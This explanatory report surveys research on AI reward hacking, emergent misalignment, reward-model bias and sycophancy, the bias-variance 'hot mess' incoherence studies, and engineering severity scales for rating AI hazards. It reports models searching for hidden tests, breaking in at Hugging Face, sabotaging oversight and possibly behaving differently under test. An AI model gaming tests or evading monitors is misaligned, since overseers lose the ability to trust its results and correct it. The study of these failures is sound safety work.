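*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that required tools and measured how often they cheated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, and Opus completed 88.5% of the tasks. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated at a rate of 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how such evaluations fail, compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with the related model DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through the same reinforcement learning and cheated at a rate of only 0.6%. The difference suggests that training for high scores can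 teach a model to cheat, but it comes from one pair of models on one test. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions against concluding from such comparisons that larger models cheat more.

A model's not cheating on one test is weak evidence that it won't cheat on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text-based games and found that a model's cheating in one setting did not predict its cheating in another. Cheating rates differed widely even between loopholes of the same type. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best combination of honest wins and little cheating, which is further evidence that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

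*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) is less encouraging. Nearly every coding model in the study, which did not include OpenAI's GPT models, tried to find the answer to a hard problem instead of working it out. Models looked through the project's history for the official fix, recovered deleted material from its internal storage, and searched the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. Some of this is defensible, since a programmer might sensibly look for an existing fix, but searching for hidden tests is much harder to excuse.

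The models tried to cheat mostly on the hardest problems. A more capable model might therefore cheat less on today's problems because it can solve them, but people would then give it harder ones. The researchers think the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer was available, and kept using it after the answer no longer was. If they are right, the loophole in the score caused a lasting habit, much as CoinRun's training levels did.

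Reward hacking can also lead a system to act far outside its task, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. But wanting a high score does not necessarily make a system hostile toward people. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) found that reward hacking on real coding tasks did not produce broadly malicious behavior, but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. That increase is the most direct evidence here that a goal-level flaw can lead a system to interfere with correction, although it comes from one set of experiments on older models.

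### Flattery and attention

People cannot rate every answer a chatbot gives in training, so a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings and scores the answers in their place. If people rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, the chatbot can learn to flatter.

Reward models can also have biases. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit a weakness in the scoring. On average, they scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, depending on the model. One model did so in only 21.4% of the "hedge stripping" pairs, which suggests that it favored answers without expressions of doubt. The largest model did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories.

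A reward model that scores confident answers too highly has a bias-type flaw, because it performs the intended task with a skew. But a chatbot trained against it may learn to sound confident whether or not the facts justify it, which is a goal-level flaw. A bias in a system that trains or supervises other systems can therefore matter for control, even though the same bias in a hiring filter would not. A monitoring tool that consistently underrates one type of alarm could also matter for this reason.

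To find out which kind of flaw a flattering chatbot has, testers could show it the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's. If it overrates the plan equally both times, its standards are too low, which is a flaw in judgment. If it finds the faults only when the plan is presented as a rival's, it can judge the plan but is trying to please the user. More capability would help the first chatbot judge plans but might make the second better at flattery.

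Whether a recommender that maximizes attention has a goal-level flaw depends on whose intention counts. If the company wanted satisfied viewers and used viewing time as a convenient measure, the recommender has the same kind of goal-level flaw as the CoinRun agent. If the company wanted viewing time, the software does what its maker intended, but viewers who wanted something else may still reasonably call it flawed. Either way, the company can change the target. It may not want to, because attention earns money, but that is a problem with people's incentives and laws more than with control over the software. A goal-level flaw can do widespread harm without threatening human control, as long as the system has few ways to act.

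### When a narrow fault spreads

Emergent misalignment is the hardest case to classify. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a coding request with an answer that contained undisclosed security holes. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity.

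Researchers usually measure this by having another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because they produced interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better estimate of how far the effect spread.

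Two controls made the result more convincing. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The vulnerabilities in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect. The model may have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide vulnerabilities from a user.

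Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this idea in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in models trained on bad examples. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four other models, with misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, which researchers still dispute, a model learns to imitate villains from ordinary text, and narrow training on bad behavior makes the imitation more likely.

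Later studies found the effect real but much less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 other models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Larger models were more susceptible overall, with a correlation of 0.67. This might mean that more capable models spread a narrow fault more widely, but the correlation is based on 13 models, and GPT-4o's size is an estimate. An earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters found a correlation of similar strength in the opposite direction, though it was not statistically significant.

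The same researchers found that models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models that learned from bad advice became significantly misaligned, at 18%, and the researchers attribute this low number to the ordinary chat data they had mixed in.

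Low rates of misaligned answers are especially hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in research that describes models in human terms, reports that models gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% of the time after training on crude but harmless ones. A 5% rate after training on malicious examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned malice from them.

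Studies also disagree about how easy the effect is to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suppressed it with about 200 benign examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first needed only 40 with a different model, but those examples were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

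A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which harmful behaviors a model has. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models after training on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They left out questions from the same field as the training and checked whether the model had simply become less capable. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviors had increased. Narrow training can thus produce bias-type and goal-level flaws in the same model, so a company that finds one kind should not assume it is the only kind.

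Emergent misalignment is evidence for part of the fifth premise, because models can come to express hostility to people without being directly trained to. But a model that recommends violence in 6% of its answers and behaves normally in the rest is not steadily pursuing a goal, and a system trying to take control would be unlikely to reveal this in response to a casual question. The reward-hacking results are closer to what the premise requires, since those systems take many steps toward an unintended end, though that end is usually just a better score.

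### Which flaws should come first

Some researchers think present discrimination deserves attention before goal-level flaws. Their strongest argument is that the harm is already happening and people can count it. Obermeyer and colleagues reported how many more Black patients a fairer threshold would select, but nobody can give a comparable number for a future loss of control. Repairs can also be cheap, and every year of delay leaves more people without care or work. The evidence about goal-level flaws is less settled, as the disputes over emergent misalignment show, and much of it comes from games or models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly.

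Others would put goal-level flaws first because their harm grows as the system becomes more capable. A hiring filter does not become able to resist an audit by getting better at reading résumés, but an agent with the wrong goal may find new ways to pursue it as it improves. If the agent learns to deceive its operators, the methods that work now may stop working. On this view, by the time the harm is measurable, people may no longer be able to repair it.

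Both sides have to make substantial concessions. Langosco and colleagues say only that wrong goals *might* be more dangerous, and most people who worry about extreme harms expect them in years, not months. Schreiber and Goldstein think careful training can prevent emergent misalignment. On the other side, Obermeyer and colleagues say that biases caused by a badly chosen target can be fixed, and Gao and colleagues found no clear racial gap in the newest OpenAI model they studied. Even skeptics of a takeover, such as Grace, Narayanan and Kapoor, do not dismiss the problem entirely.

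Much of the work on bias-type flaws also helps with goal-level flaws. The flaws in the health software and in a coding agent that cheats on its tests both arise because someone used a convenient measure in place of what they wanted. A company that checks its targets more carefully would catch some flaws of each kind. The priorities conflict more directly when a regulator has only one team of auditors. There is then a strong case for spending the team's time on known discrimination, because it is already harming people and a fix is often available. The case for examining an agent first depends on how much it can do without approval, and would be much stronger for an agent that can change its own monitoring than for one that can only answer questions.

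## Whether more capable systems fail consistently or erratically

A goal-level flaw can turn a system against human control only if the system pursues the wrong goal consistently enough to make progress toward it. An agent that sought money one day and praise the next could do a lot of damage, but it would probably not take control. The fifth premise therefore depends partly on whether AI systems make the same errors each time or different ones, and on how this changes as they become more capable.

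### The hot-mess conjecture

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued that fears of misaligned superintelligence assume, without saying so, that a very intelligent system will also be "supercoherent", pursuing one goal more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because people seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly change their aims and sabotage themselves. When language models misbehaved, they almost never seemed to be pursuing some other clear goal, and small changes in wording or a different random seed could change what they did. His *hot mess theory* is that the more intelligent an entity is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be.

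Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a survey. Four people each listed entries in one category: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans or human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal could explain what each one did. One person had two roles, so there were 14 participants. No one ranked both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held for living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models.

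This is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot. The participants all knew him and had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. A thermostat looks coherent because it does only one thing, while a large company looks incoherent even if it is far better at achieving its goals. The choice of institutions may also have created part of the pattern, because an institution that is neither clever nor well organized rarely becomes famous. Among famous institutions, those that lack one quality will therefore tend to have the other.

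Even if the theory is right, more intelligent systems could still be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 30%, effectiveness rises from 8 to 30.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was part of the team, which did the research through a fellowship program at Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

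$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much has bias, and one that shows a different weight each time for the same object has variance.

"Bias" here means consistent error, not unfair treatment, so it is closer to a goal-level flaw than to the bias-type flaw of a hiring filter. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, because it would miss the intended result in the same way each time. But high bias does not imply a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle also has high bias, and it may just not know the date.

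The team's main measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent part. It does not measure how large the errors are, so a model can reduce both bias and variance and still count as more incoherent. Suppose a new version reduces bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2. The total error falls from 13 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 4/13 (31%) to 2/3 (67%).

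The coding tasks show how closely the measure can be tied to success. A program either passes a test or fails it. If a model's programs pass a given test in a fraction $p$ of attempts, the definitions give

$$\text{error}=1-p,\qquad \text{bias}^2=(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p)$$

Dividing variance by error gives $p$, the probability of passing. A test that the model passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that it passes once in ten has an error-incoherence of 10%. On a single test, any improvement short of perfection raises error-incoherence by definition. Over many tests, improvement can raise or lower it, because a test that the model always passes no longer adds any error.

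### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, and questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. They also repaired real software. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

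The clearest finding is that errors became more erratic on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about its own disconnection.

The researchers tested whether longer reasoning is linked to error-incoherence only because models reason longer about harder questions. They split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Since both halves covered the same questions, differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the result.

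One critic suggests another explanation. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can lead to more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the question works, whichever model answered it. The experiment does not rule this out, so the finding is better evidence about how models fail on long tasks than about whether long reasoning makes them erratic. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

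The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors also became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly on hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models followed much the same pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

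Critics accused the paper of selective emphasis because its abstract stresses the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. They noted that among Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. But one of those settings is the 2023 survey, and the other uses very small models that the team trained for the purpose. The critics are right that the evidence from ordinary language models is mixed, and the team now calls the relationship "inconsistent" in its revised blog post.

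### Models that imitate an optimizer

The experiment with small models asked whether a system learns the right goal before or after it learns to pursue a goal reliably. The researchers used a mathematical function shaped like a long, narrow bowl in four dimensions:

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b)$$

Its lowest point is at $b$, and the matrix $A$ sets how steep the bowl is in each direction. An ordinary program moved toward the bottom in small steps from 20,000 random starting points. The researchers trained language models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each of these steps as a string of digits. They then ran each model on its own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points.

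Larger models ended closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that their average result improved more than their consistency. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

This is some evidence against the fear that a system will become good at pursuing goals before it has the right one. But the training data contained only one goal, the correct one, so the models could not have gone wrong as the CoinRun agent did. That agent learned the wrong goal because its training levels made two goals look the same. The variance also has a different meaning here, because it came from different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one task. The models always chose the most probable next digit, so a second walk from the same point would have been identical.

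### Averaging answers

Variance is easier to remove than bias. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts:

$$\text{error}_E=\text{bias}^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

In the earlier example, averaging four answers would reduce the old model's error only from 13 to 10, because 9 of the 13 is bias. It would halve the new model's error, from 3 to 1.5. A company whose model fails erratically can therefore use more computing power to make it more reliable, but a system could do the same for its own plans.

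Averaging works only when someone can collect several answers before acting on any of them. An agent that has deleted a database cannot undo the deletion and try again. Hägele and colleagues therefore consider averaging impractical for most actions in the world, though they expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect.

A second opinion from a different model catches fewer errors than it would if the two models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. Models that share errors can still fail erratically. Two models may each waver between the right answer and the same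 wrong one, so that neither is predictable on a given attempt. An AI monitor could therefore miss another model's errors because it is prone to the same ones.

### What critics mean by coherence

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used without "error-" in front of it. In everyday language, an incoherent agent is confused and defeats its own purposes. The paper's measure does not measure this. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this standard. A system with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, even though it might make almost no mistakes and could be very good at achieving its goals.

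Varied behavior can also be a sign of skill. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, because an opponent could exploit a fixed pattern. A test that treated only one move as correct would count this deliberate variation as variance.

The team accepted part of this criticism. One member said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the blog post, which he called sloppy. But he rejected the claim that the results are irrelevant to more advanced AI, arguing that trends measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones and are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

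That is a reasonable argument for measuring, but this measure compares separate attempts and does not show what happens within one. A model could adopt a different wrong goal each time it runs and then pursue it competently for a week. Its errors would look erratic across runs, yet each run could be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein thinks inconsistency is still an advantage, because copies with different goals would not work toward the same bad outcome. This would protect against a takeover that needed thousands of copies, but would help less against harm that a single agent could do.

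The paper also argues that a language model naturally moves from state to state rather than pursuing a fixed goal, and that making it pursue one takes considerable effort. Critics replied that grammatical English is equally unlikely to arise by chance, but that training achieved it. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that nearly every useful property takes work. AI companies are working hard to build agents that can finish long tasks, so the argument gives little reason to expect those agents to remain erratic.

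### Evidence from newer models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each task from a benchmark for general assistants and a simulation of airline customer service. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency is $(2p-1)^2$. This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five.

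Consistency stayed low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The measure may also explain part of the difference, because a weak model that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. Still, the results suggest that two years of rapid progress did not make agents behave the same way each time. The study covered only two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each.

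Other work helps explain how the variation arises. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found, in repeated runs by 11 families of models, that successful runs of a task tended to use tools in similar ways. Failed runs drifted away from that pattern gradually, and seldom because of one early mistake. If failures usually develop this way, a monitor might notice the drift in time to correct it. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes more sudden failures in a test where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes had a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's working memory was.

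A system with a stable wrong goal would also need fairly stable preferences, and the evidence on whether models have them conflicts. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested models on choices between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from that earlier research and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model with coherent values should never choose an outcome less often when that outcome is made more desirable. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 met this condition in 58.6% of the comparisons, but the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini met it in 74.3%. Without reasoning,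 the figures were 41.3% and 54.1%.

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. The two studies can both be right, because a model may rank a fixed list consistently but fail to extend the ranking sensibly to new cases. Ajayi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that size alone produces stable values. But reasoning made every version of GPT-5.4 more coherent, so later models that reason more or better could have steadier preferences. Both studies also rely on models' answers to hypothetical questions, which may differ from what an agent pursues over days of work.

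### What erratic failure would mean for control

Hägele and colleagues think their results suggest that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. This would be a pure malfunction of the kind that Stix and colleagues describe, with no struggle for control, but it could still harm people living near the plant.

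Erratic systems may at least give more warning. Sohl-Dickstein expects incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a subtly misaligned and supercoherent system might seem cooperative until it turned on people. Frequent errors probably would be obvious, but rare ones probably would not. If an agent does something disastrous at random in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but a million runs in ordinary use would produce about 100 such failures.

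Other critics think that a powerful system does not need to be especially coherent to be dangerous. People are often incoherent too, and they still decide what happens to gorillas. Training and competition also favor systems that apply more of their capability to a goal, because a model too scattered to finish a long project will lose customers to one that can. METR's finding that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks suggests that this is already happening, even if the errors that remain are erratic. A superintelligent system with several conflicting goals might be harder to align than one with a single goal, because people would have more goals to get right.

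The paper's own account of bias contains an important exception to its optimism. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the gap between the model's average behavior and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. More capability can reduce the first part and the variance, but it does not correct a badly chosen training target. In the earlier example, the bias of 3 could be 2 from imperfect learning and 1 from a wrong target. If the model learned its target perfectly, the bias would fall to 1. If variance also fell to 0.1, error-incoherence would be only 9%, and nearly all of the remaining error would come from consistently pursuing the wrong target.

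Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a seriously wrong target, so their experiments could not show a system consistently pursuing one. Reward hacking does show this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often used foolish tactics, but they pursued a higher score fairly consistently. The researchers themselves conclude that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more attention.

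Erratic failure could satisfy the fifth premise by causing harm people cannot stop, if the system controls something fast and dangerous and nobody has installed a reliable way to interrupt it. A system working against human control would need to be more consistent, at least within a single run. Such consistency is more plausible when training rewards the wrong result than when the target is right and the system makes mistakes. These experiments cannot settle whether a model might hide a steady goal of its own. Such a model would have high bias in the situations where it acted on that goal, but it could answer correctly in every test, leaving no error to divide into bias and variance.

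## How safety engineering grades severity

Whether an AI system fails consistently or erratically, someone has to decide which of its flaws to fix first. Engineers have made similar decisions about weapons, cars and software for decades, and they rarely rank problems by severity alone. In most of their methods, they also take into account how much control the software has, or whether a person could still prevent the harm. The resulting grade usually determines how much safety work they must do.

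### Military systems

The US Department of Defense has a standard for finding and reducing hazards in its equipment, *MIL-STD-882E*. It has four severity categories, and an accident belongs in a category if it meets any one of the conditions in that row:

| Category | Injury or illness | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant and irreversible |
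| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | Significant but reversible |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to $1 million | Moderate and reversible |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Less than $100,000 | Minimal |

For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability, which they can often estimate from how often similar parts have failed. Software usually has no such record, because programmers write most of it for one application. As LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, explains, engineers therefore replace probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. The standard has five categories of control, and combining them with severity gives a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

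| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls a hazard that nobody can interrupt in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Controls a hazard, with time for a safeguard or person to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shares control with independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Informs people's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

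Suppose a program identifies incoming missiles, and a mistake could kill people. If the program fires an interceptor by itself and nobody has time to stop it, the index is 1. If it only gives an officer information to consider, the index is 3.

At index 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 3, they don't have to analyze the design or code, and at index 4 they only have to run safety tests. If they skip the work required at index 1, they must report the risk as high, and a senior official must formally accept it.

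### Cars and controllability

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They grade a failure together with the situation in which it happens. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of a car whose lights go out on a dark, winding country road. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the three judgments that engineers then make:

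- *Severity* runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- *Exposure* is how often the car is in such a situation, from E0 to E4. E3 means 1% to 10% of driving time, and E4 means more than 10%.
- *Controllability* is how likely it is that the driver or someone else can prevent the harm, from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers would manage it. At C2 at least 90% would, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

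The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard uses a table to assign the level, but if none of the three classes is zero, adding their numbers gives the same answer. A total of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Anything lower needs only the company's ordinary quality management.

In Kugler Maag's example, the car could leave the road and hit a tree, so the severity is S3. Suppose that cars of this model spend about 5% of their driving time on such roads, which makes the exposure E3. The grade then depends on how the lights fail:

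| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One headlight fails and the other still lights the road | S3 | E3 | C1 | 7 | A |
| Both headlights dim sharply after a warning | S3 | E3 | C2 | 8 | B |
| All the lights go out without warning | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | C |

The possible crash is equally severe in all three cases, but the grade rises from A to C because drivers are less able to avoid it. Each step in controllability or exposure represents a roughly tenfold change, so adding the numbers is a little like multiplying probabilities.

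For the third fault, engineers would set a safety goal, such as preventing the sudden loss of all lights, and apply grade C to every part that helps meet it. They might put the two headlights on separate circuits. Grade C requires that random hardware faults violate the safety goal less than once in 10 million hours of operation on average, and grade D less than once in 100 million. Higher grades also require stricter software testing and reviewers who are more independent.

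### Software vulnerabilities

Security teams usually grade software weaknesses with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. The base score depends partly on how easy the weakness is to exploit, for example whether an attacker needs an account or has to get a user to do something. It also depends on how much an attack could expose data, alter it or disrupt service, both on the vulnerable system and on others connected to it. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 is low.

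OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, scores several examples. A software library that secretly gives an attacker full control of any computer that loads it scores 9.3, and a fault that leaves gaps in a system's logs scores 5.3.

Organizations set repair deadlines based on CVSS scores, although CVSS itself does not require anyone to fix anything. In 2019, for instance, the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to repair critical weaknesses in internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30.

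The base score measures damage to computer systems more than to people. In another of OWASP's examples, false data from an infected laptop leads an AI agent to shut off a city's water supply. This attack scores only 6.9, or medium, partly because the attacker needs access to a trusted laptop on the local network. OWASP also recorded no effect on any system beyond the agent's own. Counting the city's water supply as a second system would probably have raised the score.

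### What changes with a general-purpose AI

All three methods are harder to apply to a general-purpose AI. Carmakers know that people will drive at night and in the rain, but *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) still describes predicting exposure as one of the harder parts of grading. SAE's guide to the process, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), covers only collision hazards in passenger cars of up to 3.5 metric tons. A guide that narrow could not cover a language model that helps one user with a recipe and the next with software for an insulin pump.

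One way around this is to grade each use separately. An agent that runs the pumps at a waterworks has a definite job, and engineers can ask what happens if it fails. The US military does something similar. According to AcqNotes, a guide to defense procurement, engineers must assess hazards from AI and autonomy through the same safety process as any others. This works well when the operator decides in advance what the system will do, but it is little help to a company that sells one model to millions of people.

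Engineers also lack failure rates for AI models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI model with a power grid. Engineers can calculate how often a grid will fail by dividing it into generators, lines and breakers and finding out how often each part fails. They cannot divide a neural network this way, and its behavior may change with further training or a new release. The network might also fail in a way nobody had thought of, as happens in reward hacking.

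Testing alone cannot fill the gap if the required rate is very low. Aviation rules can require that a catastrophic failure be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. If $r$ is the highest acceptable rate, testers need about

$$n\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. For aviation that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can instead calculate such low rates from those of an aircraft's parts, but they have no equivalent method for a neural network.

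The military standard does not need a failure rate for software, but at index 1 it requires engineers to analyze the software's design and code. A neural network's decisions come from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody yet knows how to review those numbers as a programmer reviews code. For AI with the most dangerous kinds of control, the standard therefore requires work that engineers cannot currently do.

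Copies of a model also weaken a common safeguard, which is to install two controllers in case one fails. If each fails with probability $p$ in a given hour, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures has a cause that affects both, the chance that both fail is about

$$P\approx\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If each controller fails once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If a tenth of the failures are shared, both will fail together about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often. With two copies of the same AI, the shared fraction could be much higher. Ordinary software has the same problem, since every car of a given model runs the same program. Carmakers deal with it through careful design and testing, which is harder for a neural network that nobody can fully inspect.

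A system may also behave differently when it is under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, because engineers had programmed them to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that failing to find a dangerous ability does not show that it is absent. These limits of testing need not affect the grade, since engineers can work out how bad a failure would be without testing the system. But they weaken the evidence that engineers have done what the grade requires.

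The scales also stop too low. A single death is enough for the military standard's top category, so a flaw that could kill one person gets the same severity rating as a flaw that could kill a million. This makes little difference for a truck, which can kill only a limited number of people, but a widely used AI system could cause harm on a much larger scale.

### Estimating risk in broad bands

Wisakanto and colleagues propose adapting *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method used in spaceflight and nuclear power. At a nuclear plant, for example, engineers identify the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate how likely each one is. In the adapted method, assessors place each risk in a broad band, such as one whose highest value is ten times its lowest, so they don't need exact probabilities.

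Assessors start by listing what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed fixed. For instance, a model's knowledge of psychology might let it write fraudulent emails that fool particular people. Assessors also consider whether harm would come from the system failing at a useful task or succeeding at something nobody wanted, which is close to the distinction between failures of skill and goal-level flaws.

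Next, assessors trace how each danger could spread from the system to people or the environment. They assign it a likelihood and one of six levels of harm. Each level comes with examples so that different assessors use the scale in the same way. Assessors also record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card that people can use when deciding whether to release the system.

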